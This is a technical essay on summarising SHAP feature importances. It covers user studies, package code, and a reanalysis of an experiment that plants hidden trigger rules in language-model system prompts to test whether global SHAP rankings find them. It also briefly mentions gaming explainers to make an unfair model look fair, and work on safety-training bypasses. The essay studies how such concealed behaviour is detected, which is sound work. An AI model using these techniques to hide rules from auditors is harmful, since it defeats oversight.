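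That narrow interval reflects only the choice of rows, since it treats the model as fixed and the SHAP values as exact. Whitehouse and colleagues address a harder problem, using a fitted model to estimate the global score for the true relationship between features and outcome. Averaging the fitted model's SHAP values gives a biased estimate, and the bias disappears fast enough only if the model learns faster than is realistically possible. Their estimator corrects for errors in both the model and the SHAP values. The usual corrections fail for the mean absolute value because the absolute-value function has a sharp corner at zero. They therefore replace the corner with a smooth curve, which they make sharper as the amount of data grows.

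SHAP values can also exceed the upper-bound score. With average background data, if a trigger fires on fewer than half of the rows, its SHAP value is above the score on every row where it fires. For C, the SHAP value on those rows is 3.96 and the score is 0.47. The score can also be higher than every SHAP value in the column. For example, if a trigger fires on 90% of rows and is explained against a reference row on which it does not fire, the mean is $0.9a$ and the standard deviation is $0.3a$. The score is then $1.2a$, although no SHAP value exceeds $a$.

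### Changing the summary on real data

Okeson and colleagues began by interviewing ten machine-learning developers about how they used interpretability tools. The questions were not specifically about global rankings, but all ten said they relied on mean absolute values somewhere in their work. The developers used these values to check that the important features looked sensible, decide what to study in depth and explain models to others. Several knew that the mean could miss rare features with a large effect, and one called ranking by importance "somewhat arbitrary".

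The researchers then compared four summaries (the mean absolute value, range, typical range and frequency in the top three) on two models. One used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict the risk of death.

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range. A few people had reported unusually high losses, which greatly changed the model's predictions for them. A developer who looked only at the usual chart of mean absolute values would probably not have investigated the feature.

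Capital gain shows the opposite problem. It was among the top three features for only 20% of rows, although ranking third by mean absolute value suggests that it matters for most people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but reached the top three for 34% of rows. Capital gain has large effects on a minority of people, while hours worked has moderate effects on many, which is a milder version of the contrast between triggers C and A.

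In the mortality model, the SHAP values for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. The white cell count therefore matters for a sizeable group of patients, while the large range for the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

Seven of the ten developers returned for a second study. Each saw two notebooks about one of the models, always in the same order. Both notebooks had plots of every feature's SHAP values. The first also had the standard bar chart, and the second had bar charts for all four summaries, with a short note on what each summary was good for. The developers described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and what they would do next to debug it.

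Three participants looked for features that ranked highly on every chart and became more confident about those. Five looked for disagreements between the charts and investigated them. One of these five noticed that the ranks of capital gain and capital loss changed from chart to chart and traced this to outliers. Another followed up the frequency chart for the mortality model and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggests missing values or typing errors.

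Participants also became less sure that they understood the models. One no longer knew which chart to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for something like this, because people tend to trust a single chart too much, and the plots in the first notebook had not been enough to prevent it. But the study had no questions with known right answers, so it can't show whether participants' confidence became better calibrated. The fixed order is another problem, since a second look at any model might raise doubts. Participants tended to follow the notes on what each summary was for, and might not have worked out those uses themselves. With seven experienced users and two datasets, the study gives stronger evidence that the charts can start useful investigations than that they improve understanding.

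The main complaint was time. Several participants doubted they would compare four charts under normal deadlines, although they had used the charts for less than an hour and might get faster.

### Defaults and options in the SHAP package

The standard software sorts features by mean absolute value unless the user chooses another order. This matters most in the beeswarm plot, which shows the whole distribution of each feature's SHAP values, with one dot per explained row. The plot includes only the top ten features by default, so it may leave out a feature like C, whose large effect on 1% of rows would otherwise be visible there.

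The documentation page for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* warns that the default order puts less emphasis on "rare but high magnitude impacts". To find features with a high impact on individual people, it advises sorting by the maximum absolute value:

```python
shap.plots.beeswarm(shap_values, order=shap_values.abs.max(0))
```

Without `abs`, the code would sort by the largest positive value and could rank a feature too low if it sharply lowers a few predictions. The page for SHAP's *heatmap plot* shows the same change using the `feature_values` argument.

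The package has built-in operations for the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and percentiles, but SHAP lists none for the standard deviation. An analyst who wants the upper-bound score has to calculate it from the raw values, and the other summaries take only a few more lines:

```python
import numpy as np

v = shap_values.values        # one row per input, one column per feature
size = np.abs(v)

mean_abs = size.mean(axis=0)
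upper    = mean_abs + size.std(axis=0)
rms      = np.sqrt((v ** 2).mean(axis=0))
maximum  = size.max(axis=0)
full     = v.max(axis=0) - v.min(axis=0)
typical  = np.percentile(v, 95, axis=0) - np.percentile(v, 5, axis=0)

rank = (-size).argsort(axis=1).argsort(axis=1)   # 0 = strongest in its row
top3 = (rank < 3).mean(axis=0)
```

This code is for a model with one output. A classifier with several classes has a separate table of SHAP values for each class, so the analyst has to pick one table before running the code.

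SHAP can also split the rows into groups and draw a separate bar for each group. The user can define the groups, or a decision tree can find the split that best separates the SHAP values. On the Adult data, the tree separates people with low capital gains from people with high ones. Separate bars show more directly than any single score that a feature matters only for a minority, because the reader can see who the minority is.

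### Which summaries to compute together

Some of the seven summaries are nearly redundant. The upper-bound score is always close to the root mean square, so one of the two is enough. The root mean square is easier to explain, while the upper-bound score allows comparison with Sovrano's results. The range and the maximum also overlap, since the range is between one and two times the maximum for any feature that raises some predictions and lowers others.

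The mean absolute value and the root mean square are more useful as a pair than either is alone. For a simple trigger with average background data, they separate the strength of the effect from its frequency:

$$a = \frac{2R^2}{I}, \qquad p(1-p) = \left(\frac{I}{2R}\right)^2.$$

For C, the scores 0.08 and 0.40 imply an effect of 4 and a firing rate of 1% or 99%. Real features are seldom this simple, but the ratio $R/I$ is a quick check for uneven effects. It is 1 for a feature that always moves the output by the same amount, 1.25 for a feature with a linear effect and a bell-shaped distribution, and 5 for C.

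A reasonable default is to report the mean absolute value, the root mean square, the maximum and the number of rows explained. The typical range is also useful when the data contain suspicious outliers, and the frequency in the top three is useful when readers need to know how many individual cases a feature affects. The analyst should choose the main ranking before seeing the results, because in the three-trigger model, someone who chose afterwards could justify ranking any of the three features first.

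When the rankings disagree, the next step is to look at the rows responsible. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend studying the local values before combining them, since the calculation has already produced them. For a feature with a low mean and a high maximum, this means sorting its column of local values and reading the rows at both ends. If many of those rows share a narrow band of values for the feature, the model may contain a rare rule. A lone row with an impossible value is more likely to be a data error.

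## Testing the ranking against planted rules

When summaries disagree on real data, nobody knows which ranking is right. Sovrano's language-model study avoids this problem by planting rules in the models first, then checking whether a global SHAP ranking puts those rules' features at the top.

### Collecting topics and planting triggers

The experiment starts with topics from three of the United Nations' development goals: climate action, health and gender equality. Sovrano asked five language models (GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B) for at least 60 topics per goal at every level of every property, then removed near-duplicates. This left between 4,180 topics (GPT-3.5 turbo) and 10,544 topics (Llama-3.1 8B) per model. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

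Each model rated its own topics on the 11 properties, estimating how people write about each topic across the web. Besides commonality and positivity, the properties are conceptual density, technical complication, social controversy, lack of ambiguity, negative tone, neutral tone, interdisciplinarity, how much the discussion varies between regions, and how much it varies over time.

A short Python program plants the trigger. Before each request, it looks up the topic's ratings and, if they meet a condition, adds an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). In one example, air pollution had the top rating for commonality, so the program added an instruction to write at least three long paragraphs. "Age and Gender Parity Measures" had a rating of 0.4, so the instruction was to write one short sentence.

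The language model receives only the instruction, not the condition, so it can't misapply the rule, although it may follow the instruction badly. The program also uses the same ratings that SHAP later ranks, so the right features are certain to be among the 11 and contain no measurement error. Someone auditing a model for an unknown rule has neither advantage.

There are three templates, and each one builds on the previous one or replaces part of it.

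| Trigger | Conditions and instructions | Outputs it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | Commonality at most 0.8: one short sentence. Commonality 1.0: several paragraphs. | 3 |
| Two-feature | Commonality at most 0.4 and positivity at least 0.6: several paragraphs. Positivity at least 0.8: sceptical, subjective language that stresses the negative. | 5 |
| Three-feature | Everything in the two-feature trigger. Interdisciplinarity 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0: convoluted language. | 6 |

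The last column adds up to 14 trigger-output pairs. Each pair is a separate test because SHAP explains one number at a time and ranks the features separately for each.

### From texts to a ranking

Sovrano turned each generated text into numbers in two ways. The first was to measure its length, its readability, using an index based on sentence length and long words, and its sentiment and subjectivity, using trained classifiers. The second was to have a language model rate how much the text showed a framing effect, oversimplification or information overload.

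The model's ratings are a less dependable measure of a trigger's effect. The framing rating closely followed the classifier's subjectivity score (a rank correlation of about 0.79), and the information overload rating moderately followed length (0.60). The oversimplification rating correlated only weakly with the direct measurements, at 0.36 for subjectivity and 0.23 for readability. A SHAP ranking for the oversimplification rating could miss the planted feature simply because the rating barely reflected the planted change.

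The SHAP calculation then needs outputs for artificial inputs, which take some ratings from the topic being explained and the rest from the reference row. Most tabular models can process these inputs directly because they accept any row of numbers. But a language model takes a topic as input, and nobody can write a topic with 11 prescribed ratings. Even if they could, covering all 2,048 combinations for GPT-4o mini's 6,858 topics would require about 14 million texts. Sovrano instead finds the real topic whose ratings are nearest to the artificial ones and uses the score of the text already written for it.

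This substitution can give credit to a feature the trigger doesn't use. Suppose the data contain only four topics and two features, and the single-feature trigger controls the length exactly.

| Commonality | Controversy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | long (1) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | short (0) |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | short (0) |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | short (0), the reference row |

To explain the first topic, SHAP needs the output for an artificial input with commonality 1.0 and controversy 0.2. The rule would give this input a long text, but no such topic exists, so it gets the short text of the nearest topic, the second. The other artificial input, with commonality 0.2 and controversy 1.0, is closest to the third topic and also gets a short text. Length therefore seems to rise only when both features take the first topic's values, so each feature gets 0.5. The correct values are 1 for commonality and 0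 for controversy.

Using thousands of topics instead of four leaves fewer gaps, but 11 ratings with five levels each allow about 49 million combinations, so most of the artificial inputs will still have no exact match. This is especially a problem for the readability rule in the three-feature trigger, because every 0.2 step in interdisciplinarity switches the instruction on or off.

The reference row also affects the planted features' SHAP values, because it already meets the two-feature trigger's commonality condition but not its positivity condition. Suppose each condition holds independently for half of the topics and the output is 1 when both hold. Commonality then gets a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.125, and positivity gets 0.375. Their upper-bound scores are 0.34 and 0.79, respectively. Positivity should therefore be much easier to find in this test, even if the lookups are perfect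 and the rule needs both conditions equally.

### How mean reciprocal rank works

Sovrano scores the rankings with mean reciprocal rank, a measure from research on search engines. For a set $B$ of trigger-output pairs, let $r_b$ be the rank of the correct item for pair $b$. Then

$$\text{MRR@}k = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_b \le k]}{r_b},$$

where the numerator is 1 if the correct item is in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. A planted feature in first place earns 1 and one in second place earns 0.5. One in fourth place earns 0.25 when $k$ is 10, but nothing when $k$ is 3. MRR@1 is simply the fraction of pairs with a correct item in first place.

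Across all triggers, SHAP had an MRR@1 of 0.41 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. MRR@3 ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 and MRR@10 from 0.51 to 0.62. Each cell below gives the three scores in that order.

| Model | Single-feature | Two-feature | Three-feature | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.40 / 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.41 / 0.59 / 0.62 |
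| GPT-4o | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.52 / 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0 / 0 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.33 / 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.47 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0 / 0 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.51 |

The single-feature column is odd. A single feature is the simplest trigger, yet SHAP always ranked it first on two models and never did on the other three.

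### How many pairs are behind the scores

The overall scores don't match a weighted average over 14 pairs. For GPT-4o mini, weights of 3, 5 and 6 would give an MRR@1 of $(3 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.40 + 6 \times 0.33)/14 = 0.50$, but the reported figure is 0.41. Weights of 1, 5 and 6 give $5/12 \approx 0.417$, which becomes 0.41 if truncated instead of rounded. The same weights reproduce all 15 overall scores to within about 0.01. The SHAP evaluation therefore seems to have used 12 pairs per model, with only one for the single-feature trigger. Sovrano doesn't report this, so it is an inference from the arithmetic.

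If that is right, the single-feature column contains one rank per model, which can be recovered by inverting the scores. Commonality ranked first on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, second on GPT-3.5 turbo, fourth on Llama-3.1 70B and seventh on Llama-3.1 8B. Each 0 or 1 in that column reflects a single miss or hit, so these scores are weak evidence of how well SHAP detects simple triggers in general.

The model families also differ by only one hit. With 12 pairs, the GPT models' MRR@1 of 0.41 corresponds to 5 hits and the Llama models' 0.33 to 4. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for 5 out of 12 would be roughly 0.19 to 0.68. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because pairs on the same model share topics and ratings, and often a trigger.

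### What a random ranking would score

With one relevant feature among 11, a random ranking puts it in each position with probability 1/11. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which is 0.09 for $k=1$, 0.17 for $k=3$ and 0.27 for $k=10$. Against these numbers, SHAP's overall scores look good, at about four times chance for first place and twice chance for the top ten.

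But most of the pairs come from triggers with more than one feature, and the baseline then depends on how the evaluation gives credit. Sovrano defines the measure for extracted rules, where the correct item is a single rule, and does not spell out what counts as correct in a ranking of features. One natural reading is that a pair earns credit for whichever planted feature ranks highest. Chance is then much kinder:

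| Relevant features among 11 | MRR@1 by chance | MRR@3 by chance | MRR@10 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

On this reading, SHAP's MRR@1 of 0.40 on the two-feature trigger is still about twice chance. On the three-feature trigger, its MRR@1 of 0.33 on four of the models is barely above the chance level of 0.27, and its MRR@10 scores of 0.52 to 0.60 are barely above the chance level of 0.51.

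Alternatively, the evaluation could average the reciprocal ranks of all the planted features. The chance level for first place would still be 0.09, but the maximum score would be so low that SHAP's results would look excellent. Only one feature can come first, so a pair with two relevant features could score at most 0.5 at $k=1$, and 0.40 would be close to perfect. Depending on the measure, a score of 0.40 could thus mean that the ranking finds a planted feature in two cases out of five or in four out of five.

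Neither reading fits every pair neatly, because an output need not depend on all the features in its template. For example, the instruction to write subjectively has its own condition on positivity, while the instruction to write convoluted text depends only on interdisciplinarity. Sovrano also treats a low rating for negativity as equivalent to a high one for positivity, so a ranking with negativity in first place is arguably correct. Counting it as correct, even partly, could change both the score and the chance level.

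Publishing the rank of every planted feature for every pair would settle most of this. Each model has only a few dozen ranks, so anyone repeating the test should probably list them before averaging.

### Comparing the ranking with the planted effect

A low rank can mean that SHAP missed a strong effect, or that the language model hardly followed the instruction. Sovrano's distance correlations between the planted features and the outputs help distinguish these cases.

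The obvious comparison for the single-feature trigger is with the correlation between commonality and length, the only one of its three outputs that Sovrano measured directly. The ranks below assume that the SHAP evaluation used this pair.

| Model | Distance correlation of commonality with length | Inferred SHAP rank of commonality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.46 | 4 |
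| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.24 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.15 | 7 |

SHAP ranked the strongest effect first and the weakest seventh, as one would hope. The failure on Llama-3.1 8B therefore occurred mostly because the planted rule failed to change the text. This explanation fits Llama-3.1 70B less well, because SHAP ranked commonality three places lower there than on GPT-4o, even though its relationship with length was stronger.

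The nearest-topic lookup may be the cause, or other features may have had real, unplanted effects on length. Sovrano found such effects when running language models without triggers. Finding them does not raise MRR.

With the two-feature trigger, positivity correlated strongly with subjectivity on every model (0.73 to 0.90). The effects on length were weaker and less consistent. Length correlated much more with positivity (0.55) than with commonality (0.19) on GPT-4o mini, and the reverse was true on GPT-4o (0.19 and 0.52). SHAP's MRR@1 was still 0.40 on all five models, so the balance between the two features' effects on length doesn't seem to have determined which pairs SHAP got right.

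The correlations also cast doubt on how difficult the three-feature trigger was. Its readability rule should make the text alternate between convoluted at interdisciplinarity levels 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and ordinary at the levels in between. If topics were spread evenly over the five levels and readability followed the rule perfectly, the distance correlation would be only 0.35. Sovrano measured 0.71 on GPT-4o mini and 0.85 on Llama-3.1 70B.

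Correlations that high suggest the ratings were far from evenly spread. If nearly all topics were rated 0.8 or 1.0, the zigzag would reduce to a single step between those two levels, and the rule would be no harder to detect than an ordinary threshold. The models may also write less readable text about interdisciplinary topics even without the planted rule, which could have contributed to the correlations. On Llama-3.1 8B the correlation was 0.06, so there was hardly any planted effect on readability for SHAP to detect.

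Ranking the features by distance correlation would be a sensible alternative to compare with SHAP in this test. It needs no artificial inputs or reference row, and Sovrano had already calculated the correlations. If it recovered the planted features as often as SHAP did, the extra work of computing SHAP values would be hard to justify for this purpose.

### Which summary found the triggers best

All the results above use the upper-bound score, which gave a higher MRR than the mean absolute value or the maximum. Sovrano gives no figures for those two, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

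It could easily be small. With 12 pairs per model, moving one planted feature from second place to first raises MRR@1 by 0.08 and MRR@10 by 0.04. Sovrano also chose the winning summary using the same triggers used to calculate its reported scores, which slightly favours the winner. Choosing the summary on some triggers and reporting its performance on others would be a cleaner test.

The comparison leaves out the root mean square, which would probably have done about as well because it closely tracks the upper-bound score. The result is therefore decent evidence for trying a summary that gives extra weight to large SHAP values, but not for choosing the mean plus standard deviation in particular.

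How far the advantage carries over to other data depends on how often the triggers fire. The topics here were deliberately mixed, with every level of every property requested equally. Ordinary users would ask about a different mix of topics, in which the same trigger might fire much more or less often.

### Related tests on newer models and known functions

Later studies have examined related questions rather than repeating this ranking test on newer language models. The closest, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), tests five open-weight decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These models choose among declared options and return a probability for each, without writing any text.

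That removes two of the weak points in Sovrano's procedure. The output is already a number, so no classifier or rating is needed to convert it. SHAP can also run the model on every altered input, because the features are the words of the input and an absent word can be deleted. Explaining one input with 512 combinations took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds.

Delaunay planted rules in 86 test cases, including some where either of two conditions could trigger the decision. The simplest approach, deleting one word at a time, fails on these either-or rules. Suppose each of two words alone raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Deleting either one changes nothing while the other remains, so both appear irrelevant. SHAP also includes the case where both words are missing, so it gives each word a score of 0.49.

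Identifying the two features as an interacting pair was harder. SHAP recovered 57% to 82% of the either-or pairs when it worked with probabilities, and 89% to 100% when it worked with log-odds, which spread out the values near 0 and 1. The first three percentages correspond to 16, 23 and 25 cases out of 28, so there were probably 28 cases per model. These results also concern explanations of single inputs, and a method could explain those well while its global ranking still hid a rare trigger.

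Known functions offer a stricter check, because symmetry can determine the correct ranking in advance. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on data from an exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition holds independently half of the time, knowing one of them leaves the expected output at 0.5. Knowing the second moves it to 0 or 1, and averaging over the two orders gives both features the same SHAP value, either 0.25 or −0.25, so they should tie exactly in the ranking.

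In the experiments, SHAP consistently gave the first feature more importance than the second, although their exact values under the rule are equal. The imbalance must therefore come from the sampled data, the trees trained on it, or the way the algorithm filled in absent features. Correlation between the features also made the second one's score less stable. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, treated the two features more equally, but it gave too much importance to irrelevant features in another test. No method matched the true importances on average across the datasets.

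In a follow-up, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) search inside the language model for the few neurons whose removal disrupts behaviour that a rule describes. Their test cases are arithmetic and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The method found 97% of the neurons with the largest effects, using about 2% of the computation needed to switch off every candidate in turn. This checks a rule against the model's internal workings, which a ranking of 11 topic ratings cannot do, but it does not show how well global SHAP would rank planted features on a current model.

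## What a low or a high score proves about a feature

A model can depend on a feature that scores 0, and a feature can receive a nonzero score for a prediction that would have been the same without it. Analysts often drop the features at the bottom of the chart and treat those at the top as the model's reasons, and either step can therefore be a mistake. Outside an experiment with planted rules, they have only the scores to judge by.

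### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their counterexample from two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output changes with Feature 1 around the ring, yet Feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 at every point on it. This happens because interventional SHAP combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another. Many of these mixtures fall in the hole or in the corners outside the ring, where there are no data and the function can take any value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose values there that cancel Feature 1's effect exactly.

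Four points are enough to see the cancellation by hand. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$, and suppose the data consist of four equally common rows.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | SHAP value of Feature 1 | SHAP value of Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation of the first row starts from the average output, which is 0. If Feature 1 is revealed first, $x_2$ is still unknown. It is 0 in half of the rows, which gives an output of 1, and 1 or −1 in the other half, which gives −3, so the expected output falls to −1. If Feature 2 is revealed first, the expected output stays at 0, and Feature 1 then raises it to 1. Feature 1's SHAP value is the average of its two changes, −1 and +1, which is 0.

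The −3 comes from inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data. The resulting bar chart gives Feature 1 a score of 0 and Feature 2 a score of 0.5. This is backwards, because the output equals $x_1$ in every row. Someone who dropped Feature 1 could do no better than guess 0 every time.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfect cancellation, but a developer could arrange one on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited the same gap to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

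### Permuting the columns first

Checking SHAP values for the missing combinations too solves this problem. The extended support is the set of all inputs that combine values each feature takes somewhere in the data. In the four-row example, it is the full three-by-three grid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved (Theorem 6) that a function ignores feature $i$ throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point there. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), so the function does not ignore it.

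In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently. The shuffled rows then serve both as the background and as the rows to explain:

```python
import numpy as np, shap

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
X_shuffled = np.column_stack([rng.permutation(col) for col in X.T])

values = shap.KernelExplainer(f, X_shuffled).shap_values(X_shuffled)
score = np.abs(values).mean(axis=0)
```

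Shuffling keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features. With many copies of the four rows, about a quarter of the shuffled rows land in corners such as (1, 1), and both features score about 0.5.

### How small a score is small enough

Real scores are seldom exactly 0, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a version for small ones (Theorem 11). Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution. Then some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

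$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - g(X))^2\right] < d^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the average runs over shuffled data. A matching result for KernelSHAP (Theorem 12) adds a term for sampling error. It holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

Their proof uses a good deal of algebra, but there is a shorter way to see where $d^2$ comes from. Shuffled features are independent, so each SHAP value is again the feature's own effect plus its equal share of interactions. Write $f_T$ for the part of the function that belongs to the feature set $T$. Then

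$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{f_T}{|T|}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi_i^2] = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_T)}{|T|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d^2} \sum_{T \ni i} \mathrm{Var}(f_T).$$

The last sum is the squared error of the best replacement that does without feature $i$. It is therefore at most $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value. With outputs between 0 and 1, no SHAP value is larger than 1 in size, so the mean square is no larger than the mean absolute value $\varepsilon$. (An analyst who has the root mean square should use its square directly, since it gives a tighter bound.)

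A constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its squared error is at most 0.25 for any function. With 11 features, $d^2$ is 121 and the bound reaches 0.25 at $\varepsilon \approx 0.002$. Above that $\varepsilon$, the bound is uninformative because it guarantees no more than a constant guess does. With 79 features, the bound reaches 0.25 at $\varepsilon \approx 0.00004$.

By contrast, a trigger that switches the output from 0 to 1 on 1% of inputs scores about 0.02 with average background data. That is ten times the limit for 11 features, so the theorem doesn't justify dropping it. But the actual squared error from dropping it is only 0.0099, far below the bound of 2.4. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the feature's whole effect is an interaction among all 11 features. If no interaction involves more than two features, the factor that multiplies the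 score in the bound falls from 121 to 4, and the bound remains informative up to a score of about 0.06.

Even a tight bound would only limit the average error. The best replacement in this case returns 0.01 for every input, so its average squared error is only 0.0099, but it is wrong by 0.99 each time the trigger fires. That may be fine for someone who wants a smaller model, but someone looking for hidden behaviour would have dropped the one feature they needed to find.

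Shuffling can also hide a rule that matters on real data. Suppose a rule needs four conditions. Three of them always occur together, in 10% of rows. The fourth, on feature A, holds independently in half of the rows, so the rule fires on 5% of the real data. After shuffling, the three linked conditions coincide in only one row in 1,000, and feature A's score drops from 0.0275 to 0.0005.

It therefore seems sensible to compute both scores and keep any feature that does well on either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist. They wanted to find out when it is sound to use SHAP this way, as people already do.

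### Credit for a feature that a prediction did not need

High scores have attracted a different criticism, which starts from logic instead of averages. Take one input $v$ and the class $c$ that a classifier $\kappa$ gives it. An abductive explanation is a set of features $\mathcal{X}$ that guarantees the prediction,

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{X}, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = c,$$

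and from which nobody can remove a feature without losing the guarantee. Each abductive explanation is thus a minimal if-then rule for that prediction. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it appears in at least one of these rules, and irrelevant if it appears in none.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that SHAP can give credit to irrelevant features. One of their functions has three yes-or-no features and simplifies to

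$$\kappa(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3).$$

At the input (0, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this output, and no set of features without $x_1$ can guarantee it, because changing $x_1$ to 1 would change the output. So the only minimal rule is "IF $x_1 = 0$ THEN 0", and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

We can calculate the SHAP value of feature 3 by treating all eight inputs as equally likely, which makes the average output 0.375. In two of the six orders, feature 3 is added first and raises the expected output by 0.125, to 0.5. In one order, it is added after feature 2 but before feature 1 and raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5. In the other three orders, feature 1 is already known, the output is certain to be 0, and feature 3 adds nothing. Its SHAP value is $(2 \times 0.125 + 0.25)/6 = 0.083$.

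That is small next to feature 1's −0.417, but SHAP values can also rank features in the wrong order. Another of their functions returns 1 when exactly one of the first three features is 0 and the fourth is 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) it returns 0. The first three features alone guarantee this result, so feature 4 is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value of 0.17 is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each other feature.

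A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of exactly 0. This happens to feature 3 at (1, 1, 1) if feature 3 determines whether the output copies feature 1 or feature 2.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features and gave lower bounds on how many there are. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four features, at least 249 (0.4%) have an irrelevant feature with a nonzero value. As a share of all functions, this lower bound shrinks quickly when features are added, but they call their bounds loose, so the true share could be much higher. It remains unclear how often the problem affects models that people train in practice.

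### Replies to the criticism

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, a 2023 follow-up, responds to the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist. It answers that the criticised definition is well established and that Lundberg and Lee, among others, proposed it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows the same problem in another type of model by constructing regression models with continuous inputs for which SHAP values and relevance also disagree.

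A more constructive response is to change the measure. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proposed scoring features from a complete list of the minimal rules, so that irrelevant features always get 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value that could avoid the same problem. It also notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so any score that is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features will take too long to compute in general.

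A simpler reply is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. Relevance depends on which feature values are enough to fix the output when all of them are known. A SHAP value averages over cases where only some features are known, and in some of those cases feature 3 does change the expected output. Huang and Marques-Silva would answer that people read SHAP values as influence on the prediction, and that a feature has no influence if it is never necessary for keeping or changing the prediction. They have a point about how people read the charts. An explanation given to a rejected loan applicant shouldn't highlight a fact that played no part in any minimal reason for the rejection.

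However, the criticism mostly doesn't apply to a global summary, because relevance is defined separately for each prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier paper gives the example of a function that returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. Feature 3 is irrelevant at (1, 0, 1) but relevant at (1, 1, 1), where fixing features 2 and 3 guarantees the output.

Theorem 6 concerns all points together. Huang and Marques-Silva treat every combination of values as equally likely, so the data already fill the extended support. In that setting, a feature has a global score above 0 exactly when the function depends on it, meaning that changing the feature alone changes the output at some input. The feature is relevant at that input. A feature's global score is therefore positive exactly when the feature is relevant at some input, even though its score at a particular point can disagree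 with its relevance there.

The function $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) shows both levels:

| Feature | SHAP value at (0, 0, 1) | Relevant at (0, 0, 1) | Inputs where it is relevant | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.417 | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −0.042 | no | 4 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.083 | no | 4 of 8 | 0.125 |

Here the global ranking agrees with how often each feature is relevant, but it need not for other functions. When features are correlated, a high interventional score proves that the function depends on the feature somewhere in the extended support, but this may happen only at points outside the data. In the four-row example, feature 2 scored 0.5 even though it wasn't needed for any row.

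### Credit through correlation

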